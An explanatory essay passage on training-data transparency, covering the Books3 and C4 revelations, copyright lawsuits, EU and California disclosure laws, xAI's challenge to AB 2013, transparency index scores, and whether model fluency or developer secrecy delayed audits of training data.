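Neither dataset had been a secret. Dodge's audit of C4 was already two years old, and the researchers who distributed Books3 had explained in a 2020 paper that it came from a private file-sharing site. The newspapers mainly made the information easy to find and gave people a reason to care, because writers could now type in a name and see which books were included.

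In July 2023, the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta, relying partly on Meta's statement that it had trained its LLaMA model on Books3. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December.

Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 on authors' lawsuits over the use of their books to train models. One decided that Anthropic could lawfully train a model on books but not keep a library of pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The other judge ruled in favour of Meta, but said that the authors had argued their case badly and that others might win.

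Copyright cases can reveal which texts developers used, although they decide who may copy a text rather than whether it is accurate or fair. In a case brought by the Authors Guild, documents unsealed in 2024 showed that OpenAI had deleted the Books1 and Books2 datasets, which had supplied about 16% of GPT-3's training data. Outsiders may therefore never be able to examine that part of the data.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | ChatGPT |
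|---|---|---|---|
| First reactions | Amazement at its prose and fear of fake news, though many specialists saw nothing special | Excitement about its writing, with early complaints about silly mistakes | Mostly positive tweets, with complaints about confident errors within a week |
| What OpenAI disclosed about the data at launch | How it chose eight million pages linked from Reddit | The main sources and their shares, but not the text or book titles | Little beyond the role of human trainers |
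| What outsiders later found | Many pages from unreliable news sites and banned forums | Little directly, although GPT-2's data and C4 gave some idea of the likely problems | Thousands of memorised passages |
| How long that took | 19 months | 10 to 11 months for the criticism by Bender's team and the audit of C4, with no full audit of GPT-3's own data | 12 months, with no full audit |

### What developers must disclose now

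Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. Under the official template, developers name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains that supplied the most text. A reader could use such a list to spot unreliable news sites, but not to learn which pages a filter had removed.

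California's training data disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that developers must cover 12 topics, including where their datasets came from, how they cleaned the data and whether they used synthetic data. The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022, so it covers ChatGPT but not the original GPT-2 or GPT-3.

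The law requires only a high-level summary. OpenAI's statement groups its data into broad categories, much as its system card for GPT-5.2 does. A summary like this would not have been enough for Gehman's team, which needed the text itself and a way to trace the pages, or for Dodge's, which needed the text before and after filtering.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is suing to overturn California's training data law, AB 2013. The company describes training datasets as trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). California replies that the summaries required by the law help people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, adds in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that researchers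 can't tell whether a system is fair or reliable without basic information about its data.

Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in March a judge refused to suspend the law during the case, partly because xAI had relied on generalisations and hypothetical examples. An appeals court heard arguments on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November.

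Voluntary disclosure seems to have declined after an earlier rise. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models, including training data and the wages of data workers. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives an average score of 37 for October 2023. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) reports that the average later reached 58, then fell to 40.

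The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the decline because the test changed. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) added new indicators, including some on how companies acquire data. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team also made several existing indicators stricter and scored four of the 13 companies for the first time.

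In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their own models. The other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, took no part, so the index's team prepared their reports.

### Whether the revelations changed users' trust

The effect of this scrutiny on users' trust is unclear. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The Post published its investigation of C4 between those surveys, but too much else happened in AI during those months to attribute the rise to news about data. The question was also about AI in general, and someone who worries about AI taking jobs may still believe what ChatGPT says about history.

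A better survey would ask the same people how much they trust a particular chatbot before and after a revelation about its training data, and whether they had heard the news. It would also need to track how much they relied on the chatbot's answers. The warning that Spearing and colleagues tested lowered people's trust without significantly changing what they agreed with, and news about C4 might similarly make people say they trust chatbots less without making them check more answers.

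### Whether fluency delayed the scrutiny

From GPT-2 to ChatGPT, the models became more fluent while OpenAI became more secretive, so the three launches alone can't show whether fluency or secrecy limited scrutiny. Other datasets allow some rough comparisons.

Unlike GPT-2, T5 was never famous for its prose, and the general public hardly noticed it. Dodge et al. published their audit of T5's training data about 18 months after Google introduced the model, compared with 19 months for Gehman et al.'s work on GPT-2. If excitement about fluent writing had distracted the auditors, they should have taken much longer to examine GPT-2's data than T5's. However, these are only two cases, and Dodge's team could learn from Gehman's earlier work.

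Image datasets went unexamined for even longer. Researchers created Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million labelled pictures, in the 2000s. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew it in 2020, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found racist and sexist slurs among the labels. Programs trained on those pictures didn't write prose, so fluency can't have caused the delay. It may have taken more than a decade because researchers in the 2000s paid less attention to documenting data.

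Secrecy is a better explanation than fluency for why outside researchers audited C4 but not GPT-3's training data. C4 consists of filtered pages from Common Crawl, as does most of GPT-3's data. C4 takes up 305 gigabytes and the Common Crawl portion of GPT-3's data takes up 570, so a team that could audit C4 should have been able to audit GPT-3's web text too. Dodge's team had the text of C4, but outsiders have never had open access to GPT-3's. xAI's lawsuit also shows that at least one developer sees a commercial advantage in keeping its data private.

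Cost and labour also matter, but they probably explain a delay of months better than a complete absence of audits. Reading all of C4 at 250 tokens a minute, without sleeping, would take nearly 1,200 years, so auditors use software and read small samples. The thousands of dollars needed to recreate C4 would deter a student or a curious user, but not a large university or newspaper.

The contrast between early praise and later criticism also exaggerates how far anyone changed their mind, because the two often came from different people. Academics were dismissing GPT-2 while the press was marvelling at it. With GPT-3, the criticism came first, since Brown and colleagues published their bias tests before OpenAI gave outside users access in the summer of 2020. Most people who enjoyed ChatGPT's poems in December 2022 did not plan to examine its training data, and most laypeople who are shown skewed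 training images don't notice the skew.

Fluency may have sped up scrutiny of training data, because a less fluent chatbot would have attracted fewer users and probably fewer reporters. Information about C4 and Books3 had been public for more than two years before newspapers investigated them, and both investigations came within nine months of ChatGPT's launch.

Fluency could still have had an indirect effect. If good writing makes users less curious about what a model learned from, developers face less pressure to disclose it. GPT-2's fluency may also have drawn attention towards fake news and away from the model's training data. Both ideas are compatible with the evidence on secrecy, because a company can more easily keep its data private when few customers ask about it.

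A chatbot developer could test whether fluency affects how often users look into a model's training data by placing a link to a description of the data under every answer. Some users would see polished answers and others clumsy versions of the same answers, and the developer would count how many in each group clicked. If 5% clicked under clumsy answers and 4% under polished ones, the test would need about 6,700 users per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
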